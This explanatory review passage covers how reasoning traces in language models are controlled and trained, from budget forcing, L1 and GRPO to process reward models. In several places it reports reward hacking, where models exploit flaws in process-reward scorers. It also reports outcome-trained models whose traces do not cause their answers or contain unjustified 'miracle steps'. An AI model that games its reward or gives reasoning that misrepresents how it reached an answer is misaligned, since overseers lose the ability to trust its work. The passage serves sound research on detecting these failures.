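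A *token budget* is more exact. The prompt can state a maximum number of tokens or steps, but the model may exceed it, so developers who need a firm limit use software that counts tokens as the model produces them. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), the software makes the marker that ends the trace more likely once the model has used about 95% of its budget, and inserts the marker when the budget runs out. This enforces the limit but may interrupt the model in the middle of a calculation. If the limit fell after the first line of trace A, the model would have to state Ana's change before it had written the subtraction.

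### Forcing a trace to stop or continue

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that the same kind of intervention can lengthen a trace. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces from a Gemini model, then controlled its reasoning length with *budget forcing*. To stop the reasoning, they inserted the end marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". To extend it, they blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

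Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, or two more problems solved. It also rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500. The gains on AIME levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end marker too often can make the model repeat itself in a loop.

"Wait" gives no information about whether the trace contains a mistake, or where. It could lead a model to recheck 4 × 3 = 14 in trace B or to doubt a correct line. The requests for self-review that Huang and colleagues tested also gave no information about mistakes, but s1 was trained on long traces and the GPT models in that study were not.

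### Training with a length target

A model that knows its budget in advance can plan for it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters to do this. They added "Think for *n* tokens" to each training problem, with *n* drawn at random from 100 to 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with the reward

*r* = 1(*y* = *y*\*) − *α*|*n* − *n*ᵧ|,

where *y* is the model's answer, *y*\* the correct answer and *n*ᵧ the length of the output. The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With their choice of *α* = 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, so a correct answer of the wrong length usually still earns more than a wrong answer of the right length.

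This reward makes the model use up its budget even on easy problems. A second version treats *n* as a ceiling:

*r* = 1(*y* = *y*\*) · clip(*α*(*n* − *n*ᵧ) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more and a longer one less. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length.

The average trace length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Traces that are too long offset those that are too short in these averages, so a single trace can miss the target by more.

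The exact-length model scored about 1% below a model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length target, and the ceiling version matched that model. The gap looks small partly because the comparison model also had the short limit. The original model was trained with a 24,000-token limit, and Aggarwal and Welleck expect that L1 would need longer training to match it.

With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing, because it fitted its reasoning to the limit, while budget forcing often cut the reasoning off. On MathIF, L1 satisfied every constraint on 19.8% of problems, compared with 14.5% for the model it came from. This is consistent with the finding that shorter traces go with better compliance. Other developers have adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both of L1's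 rewards and with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

Later training can undo this kind of control. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can quickly leave a reasoning model unable to produce complete traces, even when it stays accurate.

### Writing words into the trace

A developer who controls the software that runs a model can also write the start of its trace. The model continues from those words as if it had produced them. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method to control the language of the trace in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. They tested six open-weight models on questions in 11 languages. When they only asked for French in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces almost always reasoned in English.

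They then began each trace with a sentence in the user's language meaning "By request, I will start thinking in" that language. On AIME problems, this raised the share of traces in the right language from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On easier grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on as few as 100 examples per language also led it to reason in the right language more often, again with some loss of accuracy.

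Part of the loss seems to occur because models use traces less well in some languages than in others, even when the reasoning is the same. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated Swahili and Telugu traces into English and gave them back to models. Accuracy was usually higher than with the original traces.

More training reduces the accuracy lost by reasoning in a language other than English, but doesn't reliably remove the loss. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for format, for reasoning in Japanese and for correct answers. The model reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark, even when the questions were in English, but its accuracy at best matched that of similar models reasoning in English. Extra Japanese pretraining mattered a great deal, since a version without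 it still reasoned in English after 15,000 training steps.

As a side effect of the training, Jinnai's model also began 84.8% of its traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem.

Words added to the reasoning trace can also change the content of the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions where their responses included a particular element over 99% of the time. Hints placed in the trace cut that rate by 73 to 92 percentage points.

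Chen and colleagues improved some models' answers by editing their reasoning traces, which gave them an influence over the reasoning that prompting hadn't. They had Qwen3 models summarise their own traces as lists of steps, add or remove steps of kinds that went with right or wrong answers, and expand the lists back into full traces. Accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models, but fell for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost a good deal at the summarising stage.

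### Adjusting internal activations

*Activation steering* changes a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, rather than the text. A common method is to record the activations for texts that have some property, such as brevity or the absence of private information, and for texts that lack it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a vector *v*. While the model writes, the software adds *βv* to the activations at a chosen layer, where *β* sets the strength.

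There is less evidence about steering traces than about the other methods. Kwon and colleagues cite work that improved compliance by changing activations or the model's attention, but that work concerned the final response, not the trace. Puerto and colleagues mention a study that used steering vectors to keep private information out of traces, and note that it did not establish whether the vectors work on unfamiliar kinds of task. Steering may also reduce accuracy, because it changes activations that the model uses to calculate. For this reason, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) includes GSM8K in the tests of its steering method, as a sensitive measure of disrupted reasoning.

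### What a controlled form is good for

None of these methods makes the reasoning in a trace correct. Trace B could be in French, under 50 tokens long and in valid JSON, and still contain the error 4 × 3 = 14. But a fixed format helps a program find that error. In free text, the program must first work out which passages are equations and which of those the model later withdrew. If each step has a field labelled "equation", the program can read 4 × 3 = 14 directly and reject it. This is why some developers fine-tune models to write in a fixed format. Even then, checking the arithmetic would not show whether 12 is the right number to subtract from 20.

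Developers can get structured steps more easily in the response than in the trace. GPT-OSS-120B never used JSON in its trace, but used it in 75% of its responses when Kwon and colleagues asked for it there. However, a reasoning model writes its response after the trace, so the steps in the response may be sound but not the source of the answer, like those of trace C.

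## Training on final answers only

Most reasoning models learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The developer supplies questions with known answers but doesn't specify the steps. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it as the standard way to get models to produce long chains of thought.

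### One score for the whole trace

For rollout *i*, with trace *z*ᵢ and answer *y*ᵢ, the outcome reward is

*r*ᵢ = 1(*y*ᵢ = *y*\*),

or 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in majority voting, the trace doesn't appear in the formula.

The dominant algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*,

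*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model makes four attempts at working out Ana's change:

| Rollout | First step | Second step | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| Trace B | 4 × 3 = 14 | 20 − 14 = 8 | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| Trace D | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 9 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
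| Trace E | 4 + 3 = 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 13 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a right answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

GRPO then gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. Let *w* be the probability the updated model assigns to a token, divided by the probability it had when the model sampled it. The update tries to increase the average over all tokens of

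min(*wA*ᵢ, clip(*w*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ).

The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Raising the probability by more than a factor of 1 + *ε* does not improve the training objective further, and a similar limit applies to decreases. Another term penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

So the false line 4 × 3 = 14 in trace B gets the same credit as the true line 4 × 3 = 12 in trace A. The true line also appears in trace D, where it gets −1 because of the mistake that follows it. In this group, the credits for the right product cancel out, while the wrong product gets only positive credit. Working out which steps deserve credit for a result is called *credit assignment*, and GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't do this within a trace. *Recycling Failures* (2026) objects particularly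 to cases like trace D, in which training penalises a nearly correct attempt as a whole and wastes its valid steps.

Four rollouts are a tiny sample. Over many groups, 4 × 3 = 12 should lead to the right answer far more often than 4 × 3 = 14 does, and so earn a higher average reward. But a group provides no training signal if its answers are all right or all wrong, because every answer then gets the same reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that drops such groups.

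GRPO became popular partly because it needs less compute and memory than its predecessor, PPO. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from each point in the text. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* also tried GRPO with a process reward, which did better than the outcome reward in a test on a small model, but the outcome reward became standard for other reasons.

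### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method standard when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by GRPO without first showing it any worked solutions. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each.

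DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates. Its reasoning traces also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward didn't score either behavior.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable traces, then added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. An early version with more readable traces scored only 59.0% on AIME, a result the researchers attribute to the small set of examples. Further training raised the final model's score to 79.8%.

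Guo and colleagues had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The model learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, which is a form of *reward hacking*, and retraining the PRM is expensive.

Guo and colleagues found process reward models (PRMs) useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They also tried tree search over partial solutions. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and when they capped the number, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a model to judge how promising each partial solution was, which they found hard to train. These were one company's experiences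 in early 2025, and Guo and colleagues warned that they did not show either approach to be incapable of producing good reasoning models.

The results of outcome training depended on the starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% through outcome training alone, but 72.6% when trained instead to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces.

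### What training on answers improves

The case for rewarding answers is strong. Checking whether Ana's change is 8 takes almost no computation, and a simple program will reject 9 however persuasive the working is. A trained judge is easier to fool, so DeepSeek avoided such judges for mathematics and code. It used them for general writing only in the last 400 updates of its final training stage, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. Answer-only training has produced most of the progress in reasoning models, although it works only where there is a reliable answer key.

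But higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned new kinds of reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models with the reasoning models their developers started from. It divides each change in accuracy into three parts. *Finishing* is how often a model answers before the token limit, and *reliability* is how often its finished answers are right. *Reach* is how many problems the released model solves that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the number for which the reverse is true.

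With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. For 16 of the models, the original model already finished at least 93% of its attempts at the limit used in training. Reliability on physics problems rose in all 16 cases, by about 3 percentage points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of the 144 physics problems that only the newly trained model solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled more answers or had the solutions read.

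This suggests that outcome training mostly makes a model more consistently use steps it could already write. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters and had learned to reason at length before this training, so the results can't show what DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from the method, or what the method does in the largest training runs.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a model with 1 billion parameters at 13 points during outcome training. They inserted arithmetic errors into its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from its activations. The classifiers did about equally well throughout, so the training had apparently not changed how the model represents such errors. This is weak evidence about outcome training in general, because the model learned little during the training, with its accuracy on GSM8K rising only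 from 58.0% to 61.3%.

### When right answers teach right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when the averages do sort good steps from bad ones. In their simplified setting, the model already has a fixed set of skills, and training only changes which skill it picks at each step. For a given choice at a given step, the *task-advantage ratio* is

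*ρ* = P(right answer | the model makes this choice) / P(right answer | it makes another choice).

They prove that the expected update to this choice is a positive factor times 1 − 1/*ρ*. Training therefore makes the choice more likely if *ρ* is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

Suppose that rollouts starting with 4 × 3 = 12 end in the right answer 90% of the time, and all others 5% of the time. Then *ρ* = 18, and training strongly favours the true product even though trace B sometimes gets credit. In trace C, the model would answer 8 whatever it wrote, so *ρ* = 1 for every step and the reward doesn't favour true steps over false ones.

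Training finds the correct steps if the ratio for every correct choice stays above 1 by some fixed margin and the ratio for every wrong choice stays below 1. The ratios meet this condition, for example, when each mistake halves the chance of a right answer. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps.

Training can take far longer when partly correct reasoning is no better than guessing. For example, a model might be given a list of *d* numbers, each 1 or −1, and have to multiply together the members of a hidden subset. It goes through the list, deciding whether to include each number. One or more wrong decisions leave it with a 50% chance of the right answer. If it starts by deciding at random, a correct decision on one number makes the right answer 1 + 1/2^(*d*−1) times as likely as a wrong decision does. With 20 numbers, that is an advantage of one part in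 524,288.

A weak starting model can also get stuck on a method that is only sometimes right. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model must write two digits. The answer "1, 1" is always right, while "2, 2" is right only when the prompt is 1. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes 1 at each position. If it starts with 1, it succeeds with probability *p*, and if it starts with 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore better only when *p* is above 1/3. A model that begins with *p* below 1/3 learns to write "2, 2" and stays at 50% accuracy.

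Real models don't have a fixed list of separate skills, and the proofs cover only training on successful rollouts, not GRPO. Barzilai and colleagues leave open how to measure the ratio in a real model. But the theory offers one possible explanation of why the starting model matters so much.

Other researchers think favourable conditions are more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that outcome rewards promote correct steps, and proposes a success rate that accounts for whether the reasoning is correct. A theorem also shows that in some settings learning from outcomes is not much harder than learning from steps.

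### Traces the answer didn't need

Trace C is the worrying case. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that outcome training can produce something like it, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They used two measures.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after *k* of its *T* tokens and record the probability *p*ₖ that the model gives to its eventual answer. With *p*_T as the probability after the full trace,

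CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between the two probabilities of giving that answer. A score of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the probability.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether the trace is informative enough for someone else to use. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Trace A still contains 20 − 12 after its final 8 is deleted, but a trace that said only "multiply, then subtract" would be useless without the question. Neither measure tests whether the steps are true.

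Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had not previously learned to write long traces, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored problems. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix task, accuracy improved, but the traces became vague plans that left out the intermediate matrices. Outcome training also degraded a model's reasoning in a chess experiment.

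A useful trace can still have a low CIR score, because the measure averages over the whole trace. A model that works out its answer early and then spends a long time checking it will score low. A second experiment gives better evidence. Yu and colleagues trained the model again, this time to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this version was on average 5.3 points more accurate than the version with reasoning. On the other tasks, it was 18 points less accurate. So on the low-scoring tasks, the model could learn to answer without its trace, and the reward did nothing to keep the trace useful.

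Two remedies worked. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. With only 64 examples, CIR after outcome training rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy improved too. The other remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the measures to the reward, as in

*r* = *r*(outcome) + *α* · SR.

This raised both measures while keeping accuracy about the same. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained under a stricter version of SR that removes such copying. Rewarding CIR has a similar weakness, since a model could raise its score by delaying the decisive step. The main experiments used a small model, mostly on puzzles. They show that outcome training can produce a model that doesn't use its trace, but not how often this happens in large reasoning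 models.

### Miracle steps and rubric rewards

A trace can also lead to the right answer without justifying it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters on final answers and examined its right answers to competition problems. They found 131 instances of six kinds of unsound reasoning:

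| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing three cases and declaring a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right answer after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
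| Irrelevant error | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle steps are a more serious fault than guessing a rule from three cases, which isn't a proof but is a sensible tactic in a contest where only the answer is marked.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound reasoning. Apparently, the model could often reach the answer without deriving it. They suspect that it had memorised some answers during its original training, but the evidence is only a correlation. If the model can jump to a remembered answer after any mistake, a correct step has little advantage over a wrong one, so outcome training does little to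 favour it.

Checking only final answers therefore overstates how often the model can solve a problem with sound reasoning. The *standard* success rate counts a problem as solved if at least one of *N* attempts has the right answer. For the *verified* rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro must also judge the reasoning in that attempt to be sound. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model's standard rate was 57.9% and its verified rate was 26.7%.

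Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a *rubric reward*. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small trained model used it to score the whole trace from 0 to 10. The verified rate rose to 62.6% and the standard rate to 83.9%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the longer solutions left more room for minor slips.

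The improvement may not come from rubrics alone. Gemini's marking schemes and the scores used to train the small judge brought in knowledge from a much stronger model, while the outcome-trained model had no such help. Gemini also judged the verified results, although human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The small judge still makes mistakes. Of the correct answers it gave full marks, 17.6% had unsound reasoning.

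## Labelling steps as right, wrong or promising

Unlike an outcome reward, a process reward model (PRM) can give the false line 4 × 3 = 14 in trace B less credit than the true line in trace A. To build one, developers collect traces, label the steps, and fine-tune a language model to predict the labels. The model reads the problem and the trace up to the end of step *t*, then outputs a score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1. If *ℓ*ₜ is the step's label, training adjusts the model to maximise

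Σₜ [*ℓ*ₜ log *s*ₜ + (1 − *ℓ*ₜ) log(1 − *s*ₜ)],

which favours high scores where the label is 1 and low scores where it is 0. The finished PRM needs no answer key, so it can score traces for new problems.

The meaning of the score depends on what the labels recorded. There are three common targets:

- **Correctness** is whether the step is true and follows from what came before.
- **Value** is the chance of reaching the right answer from this point, for whichever model continues the trace.
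- **Advantage** is the value after the step minus the value before it. GRPO computes an advantage for a whole rollout, but here it belongs to a single step.

Suppose a model works out Ana's change correctly in 75% of its attempts, so that the value before any step is 0.75. Its possible steps might then compare as follows:

| Step | Correct | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes | 0.875 | +0.125 |
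| "Ana pays with 20 dollars" | Yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 + 3 = 7 | Yes | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 × 3 = 14 | No | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 20 − 14 = 8, written after 4 × 3 = 14 | No | 1 | +0.625 |

The last line is false, but it states the right answer, so it has the highest value and the largest advantage in the table. A PRM that predicted value or advantage perfectly would still give it a high score.

### Labels from annotators

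Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of step labels and answer labels in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the word problems of GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The annotators labelled 9,856 steps across 1,560 solutions.

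The researchers compared the resulting PRM with an *outcome reward model* (ORM), which learns to predict whether the final answer is right. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and kept the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a false step |
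|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both scorers helped a great deal, but the step labels added little. The difference in false steps is well within the disagreement between annotators. The PRM's 3.5% would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough.

The ORM seems to have learned to check steps without being told which ones were wrong. Its scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. Wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in grade-school mathematics, so they warn that the result may not hold in other domains. The comparison between the ORM and the PRM slightly understates the difference between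 the two methods, because the PRM started from the ORM's parameters.

The solver's training had a larger effect on the accuracy of its steps. With majority voting, a model trained only on final answers had false steps in 19.8% of its right answers, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate written solutions. Their final answers were about equally accurate. In one example, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly computed 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second product by writing that there are "2 days in a day", an error that checking the arithmetic would not catch.

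Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, found a much larger benefit from step labels. At OpenAI, they used versions of GPT-4 to write and score solutions to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Labellers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, and gave each step one of three labels:

- **Positive** steps were correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress.
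- **Neutral** steps met the same standard but made no progress.
- **Negative** steps were all the others.

These labels mix correctness with usefulness, though the researchers later counted neutral steps as positive. In most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelling is expensive, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current PRM scored highly but that had a wrong final answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

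"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested the scorers on 500 problems kept out of training, a set now known as MATH-500. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, the process reward model (PRM) picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

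The ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's, which consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. For a fairer test, the researchers trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. This supports the main result, but it shows the value of step labels from the large PRM, not from humans.

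The disagreement with the DeepMind study probably comes from the amount and difficulty of the data. Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels, and in their experiments a small amount of step labelling did no better than a large amount of answer labelling. Competition problems also take more steps, which makes it harder for an ORM to identify where a solution failed. The 78.2% figure measures only whether final answers were right, so it doesn't show how many of the chosen solutions were sound. The PRM missed some errors. For example, it accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour but didn't account for one of them having two such balls to choose from.

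### Labels from rollouts

Later researchers have mostly looked for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from the proof checker Lean, but the most common substitute for an annotator is a set of rollouts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A model called the *completer* continues the trace *K* times from the end of step *t*, and a program compares each answer *y*ₖ with the correct answer *y*\*. The *soft* label is the share that match,

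*ℓ*ₜ = (1/*K*) Σₖ 1(*y*ₖ = *y*\*),

and the *hard* label is 1 if at least one matches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the completer continues trace B eight times after 4 × 3 = 14. In three continuations it corrects the mistake, or makes a second one that cancels the first, and reaches 8. The false step gets a soft label of 3/8 = 0.375 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as the correct step 4 × 3 = 12. The soft label is also imprecise, because with only eight continuations its standard error is about 0.17.

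The opposite error happens when the completer can seldom finish a solution from a true step. If it succeeds 5% of the time, there is about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the true step gets a hard label of 0. More continuations would make this error less likely, but would also give more false steps a hard label of 1. If the completer recovers from a false step 5% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of getting that label with eight continuations, and a 96% chance with 64.

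Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels based on four continuations agreed with theirs 86% of the time, and agreement fell with more continuations. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew. Larger completers gave better labels, and so did completers that had been trained on the questions.

Even so, when given 256 solutions per problem from a DeepSeek model, the scorer chose the right answer on 47.0% of MATH-500, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for a majority vote. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attributed this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K containing GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they tested. But a small scorer did worse than voting when choosing among a large model's solutions.

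Running continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reduces this by using binary search to find the first error. The search tests a step near the middle of a wrong solution. If the completer can still reach the right answer from there, the search moves to the later steps, and otherwise to the earlier ones. A 16-step trace needs about four tests instead of up to 16.

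*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to find errors. Weighting 64 votes by OmegaPRM's scores raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.2% to 69.4%, higher than with scorers trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd's data.

These searches find the point after which the completer no longer reaches the correct answer. A *viable prefix* is a partial trace that can still be continued to the correct answer, and it may already contain a false step. If the completer usually corrects a step such as 4 × 3 = 14, the search will miss the error.

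### Testing scorers on the first error

Best-of-N accuracy can't show whether a scorer found the mistakes, because it depends only on the final answers of the solutions the scorer chose. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a scorer to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its 3,400 solutions come from 12 open models and cover GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad-level problems. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors. A solution was kept only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of the candidate solutions, probably including many of the most debatable ones.

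The test stops at the first error because it becomes unclear whether later steps are correct. If a solution has *x* = 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give false results.

To use a PRM on this test, researchers pick a threshold, such as 0.5, and report the first step that scores below it. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which this is the right step, and *b* the share of error-free solutions that the PRM passes. The result is the harmonic mean of the two,

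F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*),

so a PRM that passes everything scores 0. One trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95.0% of the error-free solutions in the hardest set, but located only 4.0% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 7.7%.

The annotators also found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two olympiad-level sets. The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step was about 16% in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected from newer models. The *ProcessBench* rates include missing justifications and don't show how often the answer depended on the error.

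Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), another Alibaba team with several of the same members, used this test to compare sources of labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | First-error F1 |
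|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Language model as judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| Annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

Of the four scorers, the one trained on the new rollout labels was best at choosing answers, but the one trained on human labels was much better at finding errors. All four chose answers less accurately than a majority vote over the same eight solutions, which scored 66.2%.

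Zhang and colleagues attribute this to flawed solutions with right answers. A good step checker gains nothing in a best-of-N test by giving these solutions low scores, while a tolerant one benefits from them. However, the best-of-8 differences are small, and PRM800K differs in its problems and solutions as well as its labels. The cleanest comparison is between the two rows that share the new data, where the judge's labels gave a higher F1 overall and nearly double the F1 on the hardest problems (36.1% against 19.8%), but rollout labels were better on GSM8K (74.0% against 60.9%).

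They then kept only the samples for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. On the filtered data, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones. Raising the threshold for a "correct" label above one success in eight made the results worse, which suggests that these completers failed to reach the right answer from correct steps so often that a stricter rule mislabelled too many of those steps.

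The final 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained on data filtered in this way, reached an F1 of 78.3%, compared with 38.9% for an ORM of the same size. In the best-of-8 test, however, the two were almost level, at 69.3% and 68.9%. Step labels therefore help a lot when someone has to rely on the steps, but may add very little when only the answer matters.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes from its results on the same test that human step labels remain particularly important for locating errors. Errors in the scores matter more when the scores are used to train a model or guide a search. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of reward hacking when a model trains on a PRM's scores, and *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) found that noisy scores can steer a search towards prefixes that are no longer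 viable.

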